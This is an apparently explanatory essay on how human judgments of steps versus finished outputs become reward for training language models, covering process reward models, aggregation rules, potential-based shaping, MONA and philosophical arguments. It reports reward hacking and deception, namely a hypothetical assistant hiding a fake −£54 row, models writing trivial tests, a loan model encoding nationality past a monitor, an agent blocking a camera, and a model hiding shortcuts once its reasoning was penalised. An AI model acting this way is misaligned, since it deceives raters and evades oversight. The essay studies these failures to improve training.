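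Replacing the partial reasoning with reasoning about a different question lowered accuracy by 17.8 points, so the partial reasoning did contain something useful. Still, if a model can answer about half of the questions before writing any steps, a right answer to one of them is poor evidence that the steps were good. Carlon and colleagues also found that wrong early answers often had high confidence, so confidence partway through isn't a reliable sign that a model can stop.

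Researchers are still looking for cheaper substitutes for human step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to check solutions and rewards it only for correctly predicting whether the outcome is right. If the outcome depends on whether the steps are valid, the model has to get better at checking steps to earn the reward. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses formal logic software to build reasoning chains with a known first error, so annotators don't have to find it.

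Human labels are still useful, however. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model given additional large-scale step supervision had the best overall ProcessBench result, while a model trained on automatically guessed step labels did very badly. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that any learned judge of steps has flaws that a system can exploit if it is trained directly on the judge's scores.

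### Why one bad step can decide the verdict

When people remember an experience, the average of their ratings of its moments predicts their overall judgment about as well as any other rule. Averaging is a bad way to score a proof because each step relies on the ones before it. Lightman and colleagues instead multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, which gives the probability that all of them are. Taking the lowest probability is a common alternative.

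Suppose a reward model scores each step of two solutions. The long one has twenty steps. Nineteen score 0.99, and one in the middle scores 0.05. The short one has five steps. The first four score 0.99, and the last scores 0.5.

| Aggregation rule | Long solution with a step that is almost certainly wrong | Short solution with a doubtful last step |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Peak-end (average of the worst step and the last) | 0.52 | 0.50 |
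| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.48 |

The long solution scores higher on both the mean and the peak-end average, although it is almost certainly broken. One bad step among many good ones barely lowers the mean, and a tidy ending raises the peak-end average even when it rests on a false premise.

The mean also depends on how annotators treat the steps after an error. Suppose a ten-step solution has an error at step 3 and the later steps follow validly from it. Uesato's method labels only the first two steps correct, while an annotator who judged only whether each step follows from the ones before it would accept nine. The mean is 0.2 with the first approach and 0.9 with the second, but the minimum is zero with both.

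The choice between product and minimum seems to matter much less. In Lightman and colleagues' main test, using the product gave a right answer for 78.2 per cent of problems, and using the minimum gave one for 77.6 per cent. But the product penalises longer solutions. Twenty steps that each have a 98 per cent chance of being correct score 0.67, while five such steps score 0.90.

In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) applied the all-or-nothing rule outside mathematics. Their dataset, REVEAL, contains 1,002 answers to questions that need both facts and reasoning. Five annotators judged whether Wikipedia passages supported each factual step and whether each logical step followed from the previous ones. A chain of reasoning counts as correct only if every relevant step passes.

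In one example, a model gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million. It correctly deduces from these figures that Texas has more people, but its answer is wrong because the Texas figure is far too high.

Failures on individual steps add up quickly under this rule. Annotators accepted 87.5 per cent of the logical steps but only 43.8 per cent of the factual ones, and 200 of the 1,002 chains passed completely. The number of failed chains overstates how many contained falsehoods, because the passages sometimes did not cover a true claim. When the researchers checked 40 unsupported steps by hand, 21 were true.

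Jacovi and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict which chains were correct. GPT-3 scored 35.6 out of 100 when it judged a whole chain at once, and 71.9 when it judged the steps separately and rejected any chain with a bad step. The other three models also improved. This is good evidence that judging a whole chain can miss faults that checking each step finds, at least for the models of that time.

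The study is weaker evidence about how people form overall verdicts. The researchers derived the correct verdict for each chain from its step labels, so the test was bound to favour a method that combined steps in the same way. Nobody asked the annotators to rate a whole chain, and a reader in a hurry might well forgive an unsupported detail.

For models trained on completion labels, Zhang and colleagues recommend using only the last score, not the product of all the scores. Each score forecasts whether the answer will be right and already takes the earlier steps into account, so multiplying them counts the same doubt several times. For example, if the forecast is 0.5 after each of the first three steps and 1 after the last, the product is 0.125, although the solution is now certain to be right.

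Their experiments support this less clearly than the logic does. Their own model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels reached 65.4 per cent with the last score and 64.3 per cent with the product. But for three models that other groups had trained on completion labels, the product did slightly better. Using the last score also defeats the main purpose of step labels, because it judges the solution by where it ended.

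The weakest-link rule also needs an exception for mistakes that a model corrects. In the earlier example, the proof by contradiction doesn't depend on the bad steps in the failed induction it replaced. The minimum should cover only the steps that support the conclusion. Reasoning models often try an approach and then abandon it, so annotators must track which steps the answer relies on, which they can't do if they stop at the first error.

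### Actions and results in agent runs

Uesato and colleagues expected step and outcome labels to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere. Bad reasoning usually prevents a right answer in mathematics, but in other areas bad behaviour can help to produce a good result. For example, a system might get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. People can label both the behaviour and the results of AI agents, which take actions with software tools.

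In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs. A step gets +1 if it is correct and helps, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Opening a valid web address that returns an error page gets 0, because the missing page was unforeseeable. Breaking a rule the agent was given gets −1, even if the run succeeds.

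| Type of task | Wrong steps in successful runs | Neutral steps in successful runs | Correct steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 14.0% | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Web research (GAIA) | 12.4% | 6.7% | 27.1% |
| Use of software tools (BFCL) | 3.8% | 4.3% | 64.3% |
| Customer service and similar conversations (τ²-Bench) | 8.0% | 2.6% | 47.3% |

Success and good conduct are clearly correlated, but neither guarantees the other. Successful τ²-Bench runs averaged 12.6 steps, about one of which was wrong. The wrong steps may be concentrated in a few runs, because every step that depends on an earlier mistake also gets a −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. The figures don't separate broken rules from honest errors, so we can't tell from them how often an agent succeeded by unacceptable means.

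Two experts independently labelled each run and agreed on 89.1 per cent of steps. They could consult official solutions and labels from three language models, which may have made them agree more often. The influence can't have been very strong, since the final labels matched each model's on only 67 to 72 per cent of steps.

Averaging step labels can be misleading here too. The smallest model in the study had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to abandon hard tasks early. An agent that stops after two correct steps gets a perfect step score without finishing the task. Fan and colleagues therefore also measure whether a judge can find the first error in a run.

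*CUARewardBench* (2025) contains human labels for whole runs of agents that operate a computer, and for selected important actions. The researchers deliberately included bad actions from successful runs and good actions from failed ones, since they consider an action's quality independent of the run's success. The dataset is therefore useful for testing automated judges, but not for estimating how common such mismatches are.

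An agent may also fail through no fault of its own. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore use two separate human labels in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. The process label scores how well the agent carried out each part of the task under the circumstances. The outcome label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login page it has no password for can get full marks for process, although the user doesn't have the product.

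An unrequested side effect usually hurts the outcome verdict more than the process score. If the agent buys the right product and adds an unwanted warranty, it loses only some of its process score, in proportion to the harm, but the outcome almost always counts as a failure. Rosset and colleagues check for side effects in a separate pass over the whole run, because criteria written in advance can't cover everything an agent might do.

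For agents, the outcome label is itself a human judgment rather than a comparison with a known answer. Rosset and colleagues had to decide, for instance, whether a user who named one booking site would mind if the agent reserved the table through another. They assumed most users would care mainly about getting the table, though a user with loyalty points on the named site might disagree.

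## What a model learns from each kind of reward

To train a model on ratings of steps or judgments of final results, a developer must choose a formula that turns them into reward. The choice matters because training pushes the model toward whatever outputs score highest under the formula, including ones that no rater had in mind.

### Four rewards for the same three answers

Suppose a user's expenses spreadsheet totals £54 more than the receipts because a £28 receipt was typed in as £82. The user pastes in both lists and asks an assistant to find the mistake. A rater scores each part of the answer from −5 to 5 as it arrives. Later, someone checks the spreadsheet against the receipts and gives a final score of 1 if the assistant has corrected the £82 entry and 0 if it hasn't.

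The assistant might give any of these answers:

- **General tips:** five sensible tips for checking a spreadsheet, none of which locates the error. The rater gives them 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1.
- **Real fix:** the assistant works out the gap (2) and wrongly guesses that a receipt appears twice (−2). It then notices that swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9, and finds the 82 (4).
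- **Cover-up:** the assistant works out the gap (2) and blames a formula that is obviously fine (−3). It ends with a neat table whose total matches the receipts, because it has slipped in a row for −£54. The rater doesn't spot the row and gives the table a 5.

Before the assistant writes anything, the forecast of the final score is 0.5. The peak is the rating furthest from zero.

| Reward | General tips | Real fix | Cover-up |
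|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of momentary ratings | **9** | 4 | 4 |
| Peak-end average | 1.5 | 4 | **5** |
| Weakest part | **1** | −2 | −3 |
| Sum of changes in the forecast | −0.5 | **0.5** | −0.5 |

Summing the ratings ranks the general tips first because there are more of them. A sixth tip rated 1 would raise the total to 10, so a model trained on this reward would learn to keep adding harmless material. If most parts got negative ratings, the model would instead gain by stopping as soon as it could. The sum also gives the real fix and the cover-up the same score.

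The peak-end average ranks the cover-up highest. Adding a closing line rated 5 would raise even the general tips from 1.5 to 5, more than the real fix scores. Any retrospective rating that gives heavy weight to the ending can be inflated this way.

A model can raise the score of its weakest part by deleting that part, but not by adding padding. The answer with general tips would score 2 instead of 1 without its last tip, and the answer with the real fix would score 2 instead of −2 without its wrong guess. Such deletions might improve a finished answer, but in written reasoning they would hide how the model reached its answer.

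Only the reward based on changes in the forecast ranks the real fix first, and that is because the final judge checked the receipts. If the judge had checked only whether the totals matched, the cover-up would have earned 0.5 too.

### When momentary and final rewards must agree

The forecasts for the real fix might start at 0.5, rise to 0.7 when the assistant works out the gap, and drop to 0.4 after the wrong guess. The final score is 1. The changes are +0.2, −0.3 and +0.6, which add up to 0.5, the final score minus the first forecast.

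This happens with any numbers, because each forecast in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If $F_0$ is the forecast from the prompt alone and the last forecast $F_T$ is replaced by the final score $w$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (F_t - F_{t-1}) = F_T - F_0 = w - F_0$$

All answers to the same prompt start from the same $F_0$, so by construction the total of the momentary rewards ranks them in the same order as the final score does.

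The changes add up to the same total even when the forecasts are bad. If the forecaster had mistakenly gone up to 0.9 after the wrong guess, the changes would have been +0.2, +0.2 and +0.1, which also add up to 0.5. Training usually credits each part with all the reward that follows it, which is $w - F_{t-1}$ for part $t$. The forecaster made the forecast $F_{t-1}$ before the assistant wrote part $t$, so that forecast can't affect which continuation gets the most reward.

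Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a more general result. They attach a number, called a potential and written $\Phi(s)$, to every state that an agent can be in. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$\gamma \, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount that training applies to later rewards. Ng and colleagues showed that this extra reward never changes which behaviour is optimal.

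In the spreadsheet example, the underlying reward is the final score, and the potential is the forecast until the answer ends, when it becomes zero. The reward for the last part of the real fix is then 1 + (0 − 0.4) = +0.6, the same as before.

Klassen (2016) sets out the proof in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper. Let $Q(s, a)$ be the most total reward an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Adding the extra reward turns it into $Q(s, a) - \Phi(s)$. Every action in that state loses the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. The same amount is subtracted from the expected total reward of any behaviour, so near-optimal behaviour stays near-optimal.

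The guarantee has several conditions. The final score has to remain part of the reward. The forecast may depend only on the prompt and the text so far, and it must have the same value at every ending, normally zero. If training discounts later rewards, the formula has to include the discount.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a developer uses plain differences. An answer with forecasts of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 before a final score of 1 receives a total reward of 0.48. An answer with forecasts of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 before the same final score receives 0.33, so training rewards the model for high early forecasts. With the correct formula, both receive 0.31. Developers normally train language models without discounting, and plain differences are then correct.

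Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make the wrong behaviour optimal unless the developer knows more about the task.

Accurate forecasts are still useful because they speed up learning. Klassen notes that learning becomes easy if each state's potential equals the best total reward achievable from it, since the agent no longer has to look ahead to judge an action. In a game without chance, such as the basic delivery game, each move's reward would then equal its optimal advantage, which is close to what people seemed to be judging in that game.

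### How the agreement breaks down

If a reward counts progress but ignores setbacks, a model can collect it repeatedly by going back and forth. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In his simplified version, every move loses 1 point and every move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A move forward therefore earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the cyclist gains 1 point per round trip and can repeat this forever. If moving back also forfeits the bonus of 3, the round trip loses 2 points, just as it would with no bonus.

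Raters who reward improvement but don't penalize mistakes would create the same problem, because a model could learn to make mistakes so that it can correct them. Without the −0.3, the real fix would earn 0.8, while an answer that went straight from 0.5 to 1 would earn only 0.5.

Biased forecasts do harm when training rewards each part of an output only for how much it changes the raters' forecast. If raters expect more of confident openings than of hesitant ones that turn out just as well, the confident openings earn more reward. Raters correct their forecasts when later parts reveal how good the output is, but training applies the correction to those parts, not to the opening. The model would learn to open confidently, and perhaps to avoid writing anything that exposes a weak opening.

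Bias also matters if a developer cuts answers off early and treats the last forecast as the final score. A model can then raise its total by producing an answer that looks promising at the cutoff.

A model gains nothing from influencing the forecasts if an independent final score cancels them. However, the same person often gives both the forecasts and the final score $w$. If a confident but false explanation permanently persuades that person, $w$ is also wrong, and the error enters the reward for every part of the answer.

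An assistant can sometimes manipulate the starting forecast too. If the developer starts a new calculation with each reply in a long conversation, the assistant could warn in one reply that a task is probably impossible, then get credit for a large improvement by completing the task in the next. To prevent this, the developer has to penalize the assistant for the drop in the forecast that its warning caused.

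### Rewards that depend on what came before

Adding up momentary ratings in a reward model usually involves another assumption, which is that a given action is worth the same whatever happened earlier. A chatbot that suggests the same film five times shows why this can fail. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, dropped the assumption by giving the reward model a memory:

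$$G = \sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

Here $G$ is the score for the whole run and $h$ is a hidden state that the function $\delta$ updates at every step. The hidden state can represent a fact about the world that the agent's recorded position leaves out, or something about the person judging, such as their mood or the film titles they have already seen.

The reward model is trained only on scores for whole runs, so it has to infer what each moment contributed. In one of the five test tasks, an agent is rewarded for reaching treasure only if it has already collected a key, and the data contain its position but not whether it has the key. A model that scored each moment independently and added up the scores had a mean squared error of 7.764 when it predicted the scores of new runs. The model that performed best across the tasks had a memory, and its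 error was 0.391.

Another of the models with a memory predicted the score after each step and used the change in that prediction as the step's reward. It predicted the totals slightly better on the key task, with an error of 0.360, but its error on individual steps was 0.010, compared with 0.001 for the best model. The changes only had to add up to the right total, so individual ones could easily be wrong. Rashid and colleagues' theorem describes the same weakness in reward models for text.

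Early and colleagues also trained agents on the learned rewards. Agents without access to the hidden state did badly, even when trained on the true reward. Similarly, an assistant trained not to repeat itself needs access to the earlier conversation.

A program supplied all the scores in these experiments, so the results don't show that the method can recover how people judge. The researchers also knew in advance that two numbers were enough to represent the hidden state. With human ratings, the model would have to learn people's memory biases along with their reasonable preferences about order. If raters overvalued endings, for example, the learned reward could overvalue them too.

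### Training on step scores

Reward models trained on human step labels are good at finding errors in existing mathematical solutions, but using their scores to train the model that writes the solutions is riskier. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares training based on the sum of the step scores with training based on the minimum.

Both methods credit a step according to what follows it. With sums, a step gets its own score plus all the later ones. With minimums, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, and the steps after it get zero. The real fix, with ratings of 2, −2 and 4, shows the difference:

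| Part of the real fix | Rating | Credit with sums | Credit with minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the gap | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Guesses wrongly | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Finds the wrong entry | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Summing the rewards gives the wrong guess positive credit because something good came after it, while taking the minimum gives no credit for finding the error. In practice, training compares these credits with those of other answers to the same question, so a credit of zero can still be better than average.

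The researchers trained a reward model on PRM800K, then used it to train three versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5. When they summed the scores for each solution step, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics version collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 to about 30. Introductory "thinking" steps had been getting higher scores than attempts at a solution, so Qwen2.5 learned to write the introduction and never solve the problem.

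Minimums worked much better. The table gives average scores on the five tests for the best version saved during each run. The last column shows the results of combining step scores with answer checks on a tenth of the problems.

| Model | Before training | Step scores, minimum | Answer checks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
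| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training with step scores reached the same accuracy as training on answer checks in about 30 per cent as many training steps. Combining the two scored highest for every model, but the size of the lead is uncertain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combination beat answer checks by five points, and 4.5 of those came from a single test.

Using the best saved version also hides how the model later got worse. At training step 270, the model trained only on minimum step scores started to give replies such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or no reply. Its step scores rose while its share of right answers fell sharply. The reward model reads from left to right, so its scores for these openings could not reflect that nothing followed them. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on step scores alone.

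This is the clearest case so far of a judge approving a prefix when a judge of the finished answer would immediately reverse that judgment. The opening contained no mistake, and a judge who expected the solution to follow had no reason to mark it down. Once training used that judgment as the reward, the model stopped writing the solution.

Another failure followed a change to how the method compared answers. The change penalised answers with more steps, so the model learned to put everything into a single step. The final-answer checker also failed in a run that combined both rewards but doubled the weight on step scores. It began to accept long, repetitive answers as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

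Tasks without a known answer show a similar pattern. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. One language model scored each turn of the trained model's work. The score for the finished edit came from a different language model, an automatic comparison with the real trailer, or both, depending on the task.

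At first, the turn scores encouraged the agent to look at the footage and use its tools better. When their weight stayed constant, the agent began to reason too much and make redundant tool calls. Its turn scores kept rising while it completed fewer tasks and its finished edits got worse. This looks much like the general tips, where each addition is acceptable but the whole doesn't improve.

Zhao and colleagues got the best results by phasing out the turn scores partway through training. They kept the scores' weight constant for 20 of the 50 updates, then reduced it to zero over the next ten. The average score on test tasks was 0.447, compared with 0.413 for training on finished edits alone and 0.284 for the original model. Most of the benefit came on the longest task, adding sound and transitions, where the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293. On the shorter tasks, rewarding only the finished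 edit did about as well.

The test tasks came from only six films, so the exact gains may not hold elsewhere, but the result fits the theory. The turn scores weren't differences in a potential, so they weren't guaranteed to favour the same behaviour as the final score. With their weight reduced to zero, the last 20 updates rewarded only the finished edit.

### Rewarding foreseen merit

A final score can also mislead if the model has tampered with whatever produces it. Using changes in the forecast as rewards can't prevent this, because they pass the final score back to every earlier step, including the tampering.

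Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut that connection. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". After each action, an overseer estimates how much the action has improved the agent's prospects. The agent's reward is

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add all the later rewards. MONA leaves them out, and the overseer mustn't look at the action's actual consequences before giving approval.

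In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests and then for code that passed. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as sets in which every test had the same expected output. The code passed these tests easily, so the measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was much better. The pattern held across ten training runs for each method.

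MONA also prevented exploits in two other experiments. Under ordinary training, a model that assessed loan applications learned to pass on the applicant's nationality in a code that got past a monitor, and an agent in a simple grid world learned to block a camera so that it could score twice.

MONA's approval resembles a change in the forecast, but without the later changes that would cancel its errors. In the spreadsheet example, the wrong guess would earn −0.3 and get no share of the +0.6 that followed. If the overseer wrongly favours confident openings, the model will learn to write them regardless of how the answers turn out. Crediting later results removes the forecaster's bias but also rewards successful tampering. MONA avoids rewarding tampering that pays off later, but it keeps the overseer's bias.

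Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. MONA therefore doesn't stop a chatbot from flattering its user in a single reply.

MONA can also prevent useful discoveries. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and looked like a blunder until the game was over. An overseer relying on foresight would have rated it poorly. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think the harm it would prevent is still limited. The two experiments with language models had only two steps each, so they are better evidence of the mechanism than of how well it would work over a long task.

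### Peaks as a target and as a side effect

Some developers treat the peak-end rule as a goal. *Alignment in Time* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) introduces APEMO, a system that monitors an AI agent for signs that a task is going badly. It then uses extra computation to repair the low points and the ending, within a fixed overall limit and without retraining the model.

In 20 tests with small language models and eight-turn tasks, APEMO scored 0.079 higher on average quality than a simpler peak-end baseline (95 per cent confidence interval 0.053 to 0.106). When the researchers deliberately spoiled a turn in the middle, quality at the end was 0.124 higher with APEMO. There was much weaker evidence that APEMO recovered faster in the turns just after the fault.

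These scores came from automated measures, including the "probability" that a user would come back, so the tests don't show that people would remember the tasks more fondly. The formula for quality is also odd because it combines the best turn with the average of the last two, so repairing the worst turn in the middle wouldn't change the result unless that turn became the best one. A system like this could fix a real fault or do something closer to hiding it, depending on whether its measures distinguish the two.

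A preference for peaks can also appear unintentionally. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) had a small neural network evaluate two paths of ten steps. The steady path gave a reward of 2 at every step. The other gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the other steps. With later rewards discounted by 5 per cent per step, the steady path was worth 16.05 and the path with the peak 12.81.

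Under some settings, the network mistakenly valued the path with the peak more highly. This happened at intermediate values of the key setting, which controls how strongly a surprising reward affects the estimates for earlier steps. A large reward caused a large adjustment to the network, which could outweigh many small adjustments from the steady path. The mistake disappeared when the researchers used a training method that scales down unusually large adjustments.

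Veselý and colleagues suggest that the human peak-end effect might have a similar cause, but they didn't test people. The path with the peak also had a large final reward, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the peak from the effect of the final reward. The practical risk for chatbots is probably small, because developers normally train large language models with methods that scale adjustments in this way. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can choose a plain sum as the reward and get a system that doesn't rank outcomes by their sums.

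### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Developers can judge a model's reasoning text, a partial output, before the answer appears, and that judgment can become reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to get a high score without doing the task properly.

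Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61 per cent over the course of training. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, and solution features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common.

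If that last figure tracks the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. A developer who read only the reasoning would have seen far less talk of shortcuts and might have concluded that the penalty was working.

This was one small run, separate from any production model. In a similar Google run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the amount of discussion stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in discussion, but the comparison doesn't show that it caused the extra shortcuts. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

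The lesson applies less directly to text written for users. If a rater dislikes a paragraph in an essay and training removes it, the essay has changed in the way the rater wanted. But reasoning is mainly evidence of how the model reached its answer, and a model can often drop a sentence of it without changing its behavior. Carlon and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since their model could answer half the questions before writing any reasoning.

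Training a model on step labels in mathematics may well improve its work when a solution needs a valid calculation, because the labels penalize invalid ones. But a model that can reach the answer without the calculation can also learn to write steps that only look right. Developers can check for this by leaving some measure of behaviour out of the reward and seeing whether it improves along with the step scores.

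They can also penalise actions rather than admissions. In the spreadsheet example, that would mean penalising the −£54 row in the finished table but not the reasoning in which the assistant decides to add it.

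## Which judgment should ground the reward

A developer who has chosen a formula for reward still has to decide which human judgment to put into it. The four candidates are the sum of momentary judgments, a retrospective judgment of the finished output, a judgment made after the output has had consequences, and a judgment of whether each step was acceptable in its own right. The case for each one depends on a premise about what makes an output good, and each premise holds for some outputs but not others.

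### Adding up the moments

Kahneman and colleagues make the most exact argument for momentary judgments in their theory of total utility. Applied to an AI system's output, it has four premises:

1. What matters about the output is how good or bad it is to experience.
2. People can report that experience from moment to moment, on a scale whose zero means neither good nor bad.
3. Replacing one stretch of the experience with a better one improves the whole, whatever comes before and after it (separability).
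4. A moment counts for the same amount whenever it happens (time neutrality).

If all four hold, an output's score should be the sum of the scores of its moments, and any retrospective judgment that ranks two outputs differently is mistaken.

The proof needs only three axioms, because time neutrality follows from them. The first is that adding a neutral stretch to an episode doesn't change its total utility. The second is that raising instant utility at any point never lowers the total. The third is separability.

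To see how these lead to a sum, divide an episode into minutes. Separability lets you score each minute and add up the scores, because no minute's worth depends on its neighbours. So far, the scoring could still differ between the first minute and the last. But a single minute at 7 is worth the same with a neutral minute added after it as with a neutral minute added before it. A 7 in the first minute is therefore worth the same as a 7 in the second, and the same scoring applies everywhere. As the minutes shrink to instants, the sum becomes an integral:

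$$U = \int_0^T v(u(t)) \, dt$$

Here $u(t)$ is instant utility at time $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, and $v$ is a nondecreasing function that assigns zero to a neutral moment. The function $v$ converts reports into amounts you can add. If one minute of pain at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3, then $v(-5)$ is twice $v(-3)$.

$v$ can give intense moments extra weight in a sum, so people who care a lot about peaks aren't necessarily making an error. Giving endings extra weight does break the rule, because $v$ depends on how a moment feels, not on when it comes. Averaging also breaks the rule, because adding a neutral minute to two minutes at 6 lowers the average from 6 to 4 without making anything worse.

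Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only after "a separate value judgment" has made experience a relevant criterion. They think that judgment is right for some outcomes and not for others, so they don't claim that the first premise is always true. The judgment is plausible for a bedtime story but makes no sense for a tax return, which has to be correct however pleasant it is to read.

The theory also requires the report of each moment to include every effect that other moments have on that moment. A strenuous walk feels different after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer, so you have to measure the enjoyment of the walk as it happens. A report made in the moment can't include anything discovered afterwards, so the theory suits ratings of enjoyment better than ratings of quality.

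### Doubts about the sum

Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, argues against separability with an example. John plays football, which he rates 6, and then drinks a beer, which he rates 7. If he drinks the beer first, he rates it 5, and he rates playing football on a full stomach −3. The totals are 13 and 2, so the order seems to matter.

Kahneman answers this kind of example by saying that the axiom is about moments of experience, and that changing the order of events changes those moments. Mitrouchev isn't satisfied, and suggests that separability holds only when two episodes are far enough apart in time not to affect each other. That seems stronger than the example warrants, because the sum does differ between the two afternoons. But John's ratings apply only to the order in which he had the experiences, and a developer who rearranges five rated paragraphs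 likewise can't reuse their ratings.

Mitrouchev also questions time neutrality. Someone might care more about an evening with his cat than about getting up for work, and so give the evening's hours more weight. The obvious reply is that he should rate the evening higher instead. Mitrouchev also presents a deeper reply from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. This man would choose a very painful operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. Parfit thought him irrational because the day alone is no reason to care less about pain. Similarly, a rater who gives extra weight to the last sentence of a response should have a reason, such as that it contains the answer.

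The doubt about the first premise is more serious, and Kahneman came to share it. In a 2018 newspaper interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he said, "I gradually became convinced that people don't want to be happy". He meant happy from moment to moment, and he now thought people want to be satisfied with their lives as they remember them. People can remember a two-week holiday for decades, which may be why they take so many photographs.

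A defender of the sum can also count the hours spent remembering as moments. But the episode then continues long after the output ends, so ratings collected during the output cover only the start of the episode.

Even a developer who wants the sum may not need to interrupt anyone. Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people afterwards how long the experience lasted and how good it was on average, then multiplying the two estimates. This gives an estimate of the total that always depends on duration. The happiness study in Germany and Poland offers some support, since asking people for their average response made single peaks and endings matter less.

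### What a whole has that its parts lack

The case for retrospective judgment begins with the claim that an output's value isn't the sum of the values of its parts. Moore gives the classic statement in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argues that a beautiful object nobody is aware of has little or no value, and that awareness in itself isn't worth much, but that awareness of a beautiful object is worth a great deal, far more than the two values added together.

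Moore distinguishes a means to a valuable thing from a part of it. You can remove a means once it has produced the valuable thing and lose nothing of value, but if you remove a part, that thing no longer exists. A model's rough notes are a means to its answer, whereas the setup of a joke is part of the joke.

Moore also denies that a part becomes more valuable by belonging to a good whole. By this reasoning, a rater who gives a setup 1 out of 10 and the finished joke 9 may be right both times. The 9 applies to the whole joke, and it would be a mistake to try to divide it among the lines. Some philosophers reject Moore's principle entirely, and *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on it.

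Velleman (1991) applies a similar thought to lives in *Well-Being and Time*. He compares a life that rises from deprivation to success and a peaceful retirement with one that declines from a blissful childhood into misery. Most people would call the rising life better, even if both contained the same moments in a different order.

Velleman argues that later events matter because they change the meaning of earlier ones, not because later moments simply count for more. He suspects that a politician offered ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties would have no preference until he learned that the early success would come before a collapse and the late success after a long climb. Similarly, ten unhappy years of marriage are wasted if they end in divorce, even if a happy second marriage follows, but they can be the foundation of a happy marriage if the couple stays together.

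An assistant might spend ten minutes on a failed attempt to fix a program. In one conversation, it then finds an unrelated solution that works. In another, the failure reveals the cause of the fault. The user might be equally annoyed and equally relieved in both, but could still reasonably rate the second higher because the failed attempt was useful.

This argument has limited use for a developer. People care about their lives as stories, but few care about narrative in an output such as a recipe. In most outputs, simpler relations matter: whether the conclusion follows, whether the reply answers the question, and whether a correction reaches the reader. Velleman also argues that you can't work out the value of the moments by dividing up the value of the life. He denies that living well requires people to subordinate the present to the whole life, or the whole life to the present (discussed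 in Schechtman 2022). So his argument supports adding a retrospective judgment to capture what the moments leave out, but it doesn't justify ignoring the moments.

The other premise is that people use an output only when it is finished. They run code, send letters and file tax returns only once these are complete, so a judgment of the first half is at best a prediction of how useful the whole will be. The premise is false for simultaneous translation and for anything that people often stop reading partway through.

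### Forgetting and thinking again

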